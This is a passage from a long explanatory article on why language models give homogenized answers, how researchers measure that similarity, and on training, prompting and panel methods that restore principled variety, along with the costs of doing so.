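CAPA still can't show why two models make the same mistakes. Step 3 treats every question as equally hard and every wrong option as equally likely to be chosen. Suppose two models always get four fifths of a set of yes-or-no questions right and answer the rest by separate coin tosses. Each is right 90% of the time and they agree 90% of the time, which gives a corrected score of 0.44 even though neither has copied from the other. As with the forecasting models' 0.77, judging fairly whether shared training data is responsible requires comparing the models with people on the same questions.

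### Comparing longer answers

Two essays rarely match word for word, so researchers need a way to tell whether they make the same point. The most common method uses software to turn each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. The software is designed to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. Researchers then measure similarity as the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

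Embedding measures often pick up something other than meaning. When Parikh tried one on free-form answers, ernie-4.5 ranked as the most distinctive model. Its answers turned out to be merely wordy and formatted differently, and with one-word answers it ranked among the more conventional models. Embeddings can also make different texts seem alike. Parikh notes that genuinely different answers crossed Jiang and colleagues' similarity threshold in 20–32% of pairs.

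Changes in text length can produce an entire finding of homogenization. Fengming Liu had reported that conservatives' comments on one Reddit forum became more alike after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while liberals' comments on another forum changed far less. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) attributed that result to comment length. They cut the same 20,000 comments to 10 words and to 150 words. The average similarity was 0.904 for the 10-word versions and 0.968 for the 150-word versions, a difference eight times as large as the effect Liu had reported. The conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. The shrinking lowered the similarity scores, which looked like growing variety, and when it stopped, the comments seemed to turn suddenly towards sameness.

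Liu and Shu then replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, drawn from any author, date or topic. The scrambled data still reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. When they controlled properly for length, the difference was no longer statistically significant with any of the three embedding programs they tried. Text length distorts the results most when the embedding program was not trained to compare sentences, and in studies where one set of texts is longer than the other or where length changes over time. Experiments whose groups write equally long texts are much safer. Since the scrambling test needs no data beyond the embeddings, any before-and-after study of homogenisation ought to include it.

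An alternative is to ask a language model whether two answers differ in a way that matters for the task. Jain and colleagues tested this with 22 annotators and 105 pairs of answers by GPT-4o, covering seven of their eight kinds of task. They left out mathematics problems because the annotators lacked the training. Half the annotators judged whether a user would find the two answers meaningfully different, and the other half also got a definition of what counts as different for that kind of task. The two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90, so the definitions mostly match what people already think. The table shows each measure's correlation with the verdicts of the annotators who had no definitions. The top row covers three language models that were given the definitions.

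| Measure | All tasks | One correct answer | Creative writing | Advice or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-aware language models | 0.90–0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67–0.87 | 1.00 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Word overlap | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

These correlations come from the paper's table of results. Its introduction gives slightly different overall figures of 0.93, 0.81 and 0.67, in the same order.

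Task-aware judging clearly did best overall, but each kind of task had only 15 pairs. On creative writing, where people most want variety, embeddings did better than two of the three language models. Annotators also agreed with each other least about stories, so there may be no reliable human judgment to test a measure against. The judges were also given the task type of each prompt. When models had to classify the prompts themselves, commercial models were right about 85% of the time and open ones only about half the time.

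Even an accurate judge of meaning measures only one kind of similarity. According to an AI-written review on the site Pith, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Hu, Underwood and colleagues, 2026) scored 18 models on 25 measures across five dimensions of language. The models expressed similar overall meanings but differed in vocabulary, structure and ways of addressing the reader, such as how they open and close an answer. Between 2024 and 2026, individual models became more repetitive, but the differences between models grew on most of the measures that changed. The models from different years differed in size and design, which could explain some of that trend.

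Hu and colleagues also asked eight people to judge 90 pairs of texts. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with their judgments of meaning, while a method that matched texts sentence by sentence reached 0.61. Embedding similarity correlated at only 0.14 with their judgments of form, so a study that relies on it would largely miss differences in form.

Superficial differences can hide shared content. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared six models' feedback on school essays with feedback from people. The models' comments were 27–50% more similar to one another than the people's were, and 48–59% more similar after the researchers masked superficial variation.

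The pattern is different when models edit what people have written. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analyzed 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* and found that styles converged while meaning stayed the same, with variation in writing complexity falling by 21–50%. A measure of style would show a large change that a measure of meaning would mostly miss. The loss of stylistic variety could be serious for novels, or for a doctor who looks for signs of illness in how a patient writes.

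### Which people make a fair comparison?

All these scores need a human comparison. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) divides the stylistic difference between a model's text and a person's by the normal variation between two passages of human writing. Most studies get their comparison by paying people to do the same task as the model.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, object that instructions make people more alike. Two paid workers who have read the same guidelines probably agree more than two people who are reading for their own purposes, which makes the models' agreement look more normal than it is. (Writers whom an editor has invited to a debate have the opposite bias.)

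One study used 2,523 sets of passages that people had highlighted in 120 web documents on Glasp, a site for saving and sharing highlights. Nobody had recruited the readers or told them what to look for, and the site hides other people's highlights by default. Eighteen models ranked every sentence in the same documents by importance. The top fifth counted as each model's choice, which came to 14 sentences in a typical 70-sentence document.

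Raw overlap is misleading here too, because two readers who both favour early sentences will choose some of the same ones even if they share no view of the content. Nakayashiki and Watanabe estimated this effect by repeatedly replacing each chosen sentence with one of similar length and position in the document.

| | Shared sentences, of 14 | Expected from position and length | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
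| Two readers | 4.1 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 2.8 |

The excess agreement, as a share of the 14 sentences, was 0.04 for the readers and 0.20 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival companies. Two attempts by GPT-4o had an excess of only 0.10. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 are an extreme pair, however. The median for all 153 pairs of models was 0.093, a little over twice the readers' figure, and the smallest models agreed no more than readers did. No model agreed with readers detectably more than readers agreed with one another.

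The size of the gap depends on how the researchers trimmed the lists. A model's 14 sentences were its top choices, while a reader who had highlighted 21 sentences kept a random 14. When the researchers trimmed the models' choices in the same random way, the gap between models and readers halved. It remained well above zero except for the readers who had highlighted the most sentences, where neither the models nor the readers agreed among themselves more than would be expected by chance.

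A harder problem is that the models were given a task and the readers were not. One reader may be collecting quotations while another is checking a date, so they can highlight different sentences without disagreeing about which are important. The task also affected what a model chose. When the researchers asked it to predict what readers would highlight, instead of ranking sentences by importance, its overlap with its earlier choices fell to 39% of the overlap they got by repeating the original request. Rewording that request only reduced the overlap to 91%. Uninstructed readers are therefore the right comparison for measuring how much variety is lost when models replace people's own reading, but instructed readers, despite their bias, are better for testing whether models judge importance more uniformly than people. A study that included both groups could measure how much of the gap comes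 from the instructions. It would also help if people with no stake in Glasp ran it, since one of the existing study's two authors operates the site.

### Variety for good reasons and bad

Suppose three assistants each answer the question about the elderly parent many times, and each gives the three views in exactly the survey's proportions. Each assistant's answers have an entropy of 1.41 bits and zero divergence from the public's. The first assistant changes its answer when a user mentions a spare room or a failing marriage. The second changes its answer when a user writes "Dad" instead of "my father". The third sometimes invents a law that obliges children to house their parents. Only the first assistant's variety is worth having, but no diversity score can distinguish it from the variety of the other two.

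A score that simply rewards difference can improve as a system gets worse. The chatbots that recommended wildly different antibiotic doses for the same patient would score well on entropy. When Jain and colleagues raised the temperature or asked models in general terms for diverse answers, the models gave about two different answers on average to questions with one correct answer, which would also raise such a score.

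To separate principled variation from noise, a researcher has to change the question and compare the answers. Variation that appears when the prompt is merely repeated or reworded is noise, but if the answer changes with a fact that people would consider relevant, there may be a reason behind it. The researcher then has to check that the reason is true and that it predicts other judgments, as with Carla's objection to public ridicule.

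## How to keep disagreement

The easiest ways to reduce convergence are to change the prompt or the sampling settings. It takes more work to change how developers train the model, or to assemble a panel of several models and people.

### Asking differently

Raising the temperature mostly changes an answer's wording. One or two points in the text determine what the answer is about, and at those points one option often has nearly all the probability. At many other points, the model chooses between similar phrases whose probabilities are closer. Suppose a model is asked for a metaphor for time. At temperature 1, it picks a river with 99% probability and a weaver with 1%, then makes twenty choices of wording that are each 60–40. Two answers will almost never match word for word, but 98% of pairs will use the same metaphor. At temperature 1.5, 91% still will.

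One way to avoid this is to randomise the plan instead of the prose. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes a method in which the model drafts a plan at temperature 1.2, and a second call writes the answer from that plan at the normal temperature. But if rivers dominate the plans, they will still dominate the answers.

Switching off a model's step-by-step reasoning also helps make its one-word answers less predictable. Parikh compared 25 models with and without reasoning, and 22 gave more conventional answers when they reasoned first. Few people would want to give up reasoning on hard questions for this benefit.

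Verbalized sampling asks a model for several answers at once, each with a probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest a prompt that requests five responses, drawn either from the full range of possible responses or only from those with a probability below 0.10. They argue that post-training pushes a model towards the most typical reply to each kind of request. Asking for a joke therefore tends to produce a single well-worn one, whereas the typical reply to a request for a range of jokes is a varied set.

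When asked directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", a model kept writing about a woman named Elara who had vanished from her partner's bed. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about an email from an old friend, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables. Across poems, stories and jokes, the method raised an embedding-based diversity score by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. For poems by Tulu 3 70B, an open model, it kept 66.8% of the base model's variety, compared with 23.8% for direct requests. Larger models gained more diversity, while smaller ones wrote somewhat worse when they had to produce several answers at once.

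Zhang and colleagues also asked people to rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list achieved nearly all of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* also found little benefit from asking for probabilities on simple questions with many right answers. With lists of up to fifty answers, adding probabilities lowered GPT-4o's coverage of the valid answers from 89.8% to 84.3%, and Zhang and colleagues' original prompt reached 68.6%. Probabilities may therefore be worth including for poems and stories, but a plain list is enough for simple requests such as naming cheeses.

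A list shows each user the range of answers, but if most users take the first item, most will still end up with the same answer. To prevent this, software would have to draw an item at random for each user. Even then, the proportions can be wrong. *Sample What You Say* (2026) points out that restoring diversity is no substitute for matching a stated distribution. If a model used to tell everyone to take an elderly parent in and now recommends a care home half the time, its answers are more varied but may be no closer to public opinion.

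### Saying what should vary

A general instruction to be diverse doesn't specify which part of the answer should change. Jain and colleagues specify this in two steps. The model first sorts the request into one of their eight kinds of task, then receives an instruction written for that kind. For a maths problem, they tell the model that there is one correct answer and ask for different ways to reach it. For a story, they ask for changes in tone, genre, point of view, theme and structure.

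In five attempts at a maths problem, this method produced two or three strategies, while a general request for diversity did not vary the strategy. On questions with one correct answer, the three commercial models tested kept giving one answer with this method, while general requests and high temperatures produced about two. The method made no significant difference to naming one of many correct answers or rolling a die, presumably because it is already clear what variety means in those tasks.

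The method depends on the sorting, which open models got wrong about half the time. Even perfect sorting would suppress the disagreement that a forecasting crowd needs, so whoever runs the crowd has to override the sorting.

Telling models to avoid the obvious answer is simpler but works badly, because they tend to agree on the next most obvious one, as they did with mustard and durian. Some models rarely go beyond the second or third most common answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 didn't give the most common answer in Parikh's census, it gave one of those two 82% of the time. A program that picks at random from a long list doesn't have this problem.

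### Rewarding variety in training

Prompts leave the model's underlying probabilities as they are. Training can change them if the reward for an answer depends on the other answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduced a method of this kind called DARLING:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A reward model scores the quality of each.
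3. A classifier decides which answers mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it.
4. Each answer's reward is its quality multiplied by its diversity, and training favours answers whose reward is above the group's average.

Their example has four jokes about programming, two of which play on the double meaning of "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity is 2/3. The other two jokes each differ from all the rest, so their diversity is 1. The quality scores in this table are invented. A joke's "push" is how far it is above or below the group's average, and a positive push makes the joke more likely.

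| Joke | Quality | Push from quality alone | Quality × diversity | Push with DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each bug joke | 0.9 | +0.175 | 0.6 | +0.025 |
| A different good joke | 0.8 | +0.075 | 0.8 | +0.225 |
| A different bad joke | 0.3 | −0.425 | 0.3 | −0.275 |

The slightly weaker but original joke is now encouraged most. The bad joke still scores low, because multiplying quality by difference gives it little credit for being different.

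Li and colleagues tested DARLING on Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary reinforcement learning cut the number of distinct answers on a novelty test from 5.28 to 2.08, while DARLING raised it slightly to 5.49. On a general test of quality, the model won 31.9% of comparisons before training, 48.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 55.2% after DARLING. After training with DARLING, a 70-billion-parameter model that had recommended Amazon all four times when asked about buying a leather wallet suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy. But the classifier that supplied the reward learned from the same human labels as the one used in the novelty test, so part of the gain in distinct answers may come from training towards the test.

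*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) makes the variety optional with a method called MODA, which trains one model under six instructions that consist only of "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on. Each answer gets a bonus based on its distance from the most similar answer given under another role. Only answers that pass a quality threshold get the bonus, and the threshold depends on how well the original model did on the same prompt. A user who wants one ordinary answer can leave the role out.

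Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, up from 18 before training. On a held-out set of open-ended requests, diversity rose from 0.13 to 0.48, and average accuracy on seven ordinary tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. Giving the original model the numbered roles had much less effect without the training. Training on the diversity bonus alone produced the most varied answers, but accuracy collapsed when the model used its roles.

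The quality threshold doesn't filter out every weak answer. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The trained model's roles named *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Night Tiger*, *The Midnight Library* and *The Great Gatsby*. Four of these six titles contain "night", which suggests that the roles were varying a word in the title as much as choosing a book. *The Night Fire*, a crime thriller, is also a doubtful answer to the question.

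### Matching a chosen distribution

DARLING and MODA encourage different answers without controlling how often each appears. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, reward a model for matching shares that the developer chooses. The simplest version of their reward is

reward = target share − observed share

Suppose a developer wants a model to simulate respondents to the imagined survey on housing a parent. The model writes 20 answers. Eighteen express a firm duty and two express a conditional one.

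| View | Target | Observed | Reward for each such answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm duty | 55% | 90% | −0.35 |
| Duty if there is room and money | 30% | 10% | +0.20 |
| No duty | 15% | 0% | none to reward |

The firm view becomes less common and the conditional one more common, until their shares match the target shares and the rewards reach zero. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling error and practical adjustments, this reward moves the model in the direction that most quickly reduces the squared differences between the actual and target shares. In their experiments, other versions of the reward, based on the KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences, came closer to uneven targets.

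The main weakness, shown in the bottom row of the table, is that this method, like other reinforcement learning, can't reward a view that the model never expresses. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore began the maths and programming experiments with supervised fine-tuning so that the model could produce answers in every category. Their categories were also easy to recognise, such as the language in which a model wrote out a maths solution. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model drifted from a nearly even mix of five languages towards Chinese on one set of problems and Spanish on another, which shows that the favoured language can be arbitrary. Matching the target reduced accuracy somewhat.

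The method is better suited to simulated surveys and synthetic data than to giving advice. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to write several candidate answers in one reply. A doctor using it for diagnosis, for instance, would see the alternatives together. Their models covered more of the correct answers than models trained to give one answer, and used fewer tokens than competing methods of producing several.

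Developers with access to a model's weights may be able to make its answers more varied without retraining it. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores a selected block of the model's layers to their weights from before post-training. This increased variety on open-ended questions while keeping precision high, and it still helped when combined with verbalized sampling. Restoring the same number of layers at the beginning or end of the model worked less well.

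### Keeping annotators' disagreement in the reward

These methods still need something to judge quality, and an ordinary reward model has already merged its annotators' preferences into one score. The simplest improvement is to record that 60% of annotators preferred an answer, not just that the majority did. But a reward model with one score per answer can represent a 60–40 split only by giving the two answers similar scores, so it can't distinguish two answers that everyone finds about equally good from two that divide people sharply.

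A distributional reward model gives each answer an average score, r, and a spread, s. The probability that someone prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is then

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out a flaw. Doubling every average and every spread leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't show how large the spread is.

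Their remedy is to also ask whether each answer clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and 84% of people think answer A clears the low bar while 50% think it clears the high one. These shares correspond to 1 and 0 on the bell curve. Dividing the distance between the bars by the difference between these values gives a spread of (1 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 1, and the average is 1. If 69% think answer B clears the low bar and 50% think it clears the high one, the values are 0.5 and 0, so B has the same average but a spread of 2. B is therefore more divisive than A, but a single score would not show this.

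Fang and colleagues prove that two bars are enough, and report better reward models and better-trained language models on four sets of divided preferences. However, they took their labels for the bars from other reward models and language-model judges, because existing datasets rarely include such ratings from people. The measured spread therefore depends partly on which answers those models rate highly.

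An average and a spread also describe a single hump. People's scores for an answer that firmly says "take your father in" may form two, one high and one low. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single score with a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. The model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt and the answer, until a score is left. Repeating this many times gives a collection of scores that can take any shape. Wang and colleagues compared these collections with repeated human ratings and found more separate humps where people disagreed more.

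The disagreement can still disappear at the next step, because training usually needs one number per answer. Wang and colleagues use the average by default, but also test a cautious score that marks an answer down for uncertainty. Suppose half of all people rate a firm answer 9 out of 10 and half rate it 3, while everyone rates "it depends" 5. The firm answer has the higher average, 6, but subtracting its standard deviation of 3 lowers its score to 3, below "it depends". This penalty is sensible when a low score means danger, but on a question of values it would favor answers that offend nobody.

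Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, keeps the annotators separate for longer. The system learns to predict how each annotator would label an item, and the user chooses which of them sit on a simulated jury. The football club could compare how a jury of people who had received online abuse and a jury of season-ticket holders would judge the comment about the goalkeeper. The user still has to decide whose views count, but makes that decision explicitly by choosing the jury.

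Modelling individuals takes more than a description of them. Chen and colleagues found that annotators' labels and explanations are recognisable over many items, and tried to make language models imitate each annotator. Showing a model 50 of a person's annotations, or a written profile of that person, gave limited and unstable results. Fine-tuning a separate small add-on for each person worked better. The best method then trained the add-on to prefer that person's explanation of an item to another annotator's. But an add-on learns a person's misreadings along with their values, so someone still has to check the reasons.

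### Training a model to present several views

For advice, the aim is usually to put the reasonable views into one answer. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, reward a model for doing this. The model lists its perspectives and then summarises them in ordinary prose. Software matches the list one to one with a reference list, so repeating a view earns nothing extra. Suppose there are five reference views and the model lists four. If three of the four match and two are near-duplicates of each other, coverage is 3/5 and uniqueness is 3/4. The reward combines these two scores, with a small bonus for correct formatting.

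The table shows how well replies from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, covered the reference views, as scored automatically out of 100.

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 16.6 |
| Prompt that asks for several perspectives | 27.2 |
| After training, with an ordinary prompt | 46.7 |

The training clearly teaches the model to produce more of the listed views. It is less certain that these are the views people hold, because a model generated the original perspectives and people only reviewed them. Fu and colleagues also had language models add perspectives until every situation had at least five. Some situations have only two serious sides, and a model trained on this data may learn to invent the other three. The model also gets no credit for coverage when it produces a view missing from the reference list, however many people hold that view.

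Fu and colleagues compare their method with Modular Pluralism, which uses separate models for different communities and another model to merge their contributions into one answer. A developer can add a neglected community without retraining everything else. But running several models for every question is slow and complicated, and the minority's argument can be lost if the merging is done poorly. On Fu and colleagues' test, their single trained model scored 19.1% higher than a modular system.

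### Panels of models and people

A panel can also use models that nobody has retrained. The members should be about equally accurate but make different errors, which the organiser can check by comparing their answers to past questions. A good individual record isn't enough, as the forecasting team that depended on its third-best model showed. Choosing models from different developers is a reasonable start. Parikh found that for 56 of 93 models, the model with the most similar unusual answers came from the same family, compared with about 43 expected by chance. The difference is modest, so models from different developers may still make the same errors.

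Assigning personas to copies of one model is an easier but usually weaker substitute. A persona can direct attention, so a reviewer told to look for formal rigour may well find different faults from one told to look at the experiments. But neither gains any knowledge from the instruction. If the underlying model doesn't know that a collaboration at CERN keeps its analysis code internal, both reviewers can complain that the code is missing, just in different words. Personas that name a social group also risk caricature. An organiser can test a set of personas on questions with known answers, and count those that make the same mistakes as roughly one judge.

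Each model on a panel should commit to an answer before it sees the others' answers. Models that discuss a question can switch to the majority's answer, as people do, which hides how uncertain the panel was. Giving each model its own part of the evidence makes them less likely to switch.

| First votes | How often this happens | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 99% |
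| 4–1 | 39% | 93% |
| 3–2 | 44% | 70% |

If the minority always adopts the majority's answer, every discussion ends 5–0. The majority is still right 84% of the time overall, but a user who sees only the final vote can't tell an answer that is 99% likely to be right from one that is 70% likely. If everyone instead follows whoever speaks first, accuracy falls to 70%. A panel whose members only sometimes yield to others would lose less.

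These points suggest a procedure:

1. Choose members by their past errors, and give them different evidence where possible.
2. Record each member's answer and reasons before any discussion.
3. Let members exchange evidence and arguments before they see the vote.
4. Combine the answers if the question has one correct answer. If the aim is to find faults or ideas, keep every item that survives a check, even if only one member raised it.
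5. Publish the combined answer with the first votes and the best reason for dissent.

When coverage matters, people should remain the majority of the panel until someone shows that adding an AI turns up as many new things as adding a person. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI did little harm, but that result doesn't justify replacing a second.

Publishing the spread of forecasts alongside the average takes almost no extra work. Five forecasters who all say 40% have the same average as five who say 10%, 10%, 10%, 80% and 90%. The second group has probably either misread the question or failed to share something important, but a reader who sees only the average has no reason to look for either problem.

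### What variety costs

The most serious drawback is invented disagreement. A system that gives two answers to a question with one correct answer is worse than one that repeats itself, and a reader can't tell from the answers alone that the second exists only because of the prompt. Checking whether the evidence settles a question before asking for variety removes much of this risk. Jain and colleagues tried building such a check into training by replacing DARLING's classifier with judges that took the type of task into account. In these preliminary experiments, the judges increased useful variety and could suppress variety on questions that should have one answer.

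Variety also makes a system harder to test. If a model gives a harmful answer one time in a hundred, a tester who tries the prompt 50 times has a 60% chance of never seeing it. A bank that wants every customer to hear the same explanation of a fee has good reason to leave variety switched off. MODA allows this, but a permanently more varied model doesn't. Five short answers in one reply add little to the cost, while a panel of five models costs about five times as much as one.

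People disagree most about whether variety must lower quality. Those who think it must can point to MODA's results. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the method tripled diversity on a novelty test, but the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. With reasoning off, on a task that asked for the next paper in a line of research, quality fell from 4.25 to 3.96 and diversity barely rose. *Forty Shades of Blue* also retrained DARLING on a different model, where average accuracy on ordinary tests fell from 62.9% to 57.9% with one set of training data and stayed level with another. Li and colleagues reported better results for DARLING, although methods often do worse when competitors test them.

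Jain and colleagues reply that much of the trade-off between diversity and quality comes from poor measurement. When they measured diversity by vocabulary and quality with a general reward model, higher diversity clearly came with lower quality. When they counted only differences that matter for the task and graded quality with a checklist written for each prompt, the loss nearly vanished for GPT-4o, though it was more noticeable for open models. Their explanation is plausible, because reward models trained on human preferences tend to score familiar answers higher and so penalise variety itself. But language models wrote the checklists and did the grading, and their five-point scale could miss a small loss.

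Varied output can also improve the models trained on it. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 maths problems and trained smaller models on them. Before training, the smaller models averaged 32.8% on three maths tests. Training on problems written one at a time lowered the average to 30.6%, while training on problems from the most successful form of verbalized sampling raised it to 37.5%.

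Both sides seem right, but about different starting points. A model that has settled on one of ten equally good answers can use the other nine without losing quality. Once it uses all ten, further variety has to come from worse answers. How much worse they can acceptably be depends on how they will be used. On a test of scientific hypotheses, MODA made a set of suggestions nearly four times as varied, while average quality fell from 4.03 to 3.80. A researcher who will read six hypotheses and test the best would probably accept that drop, but someone who will act on the first answer would not.
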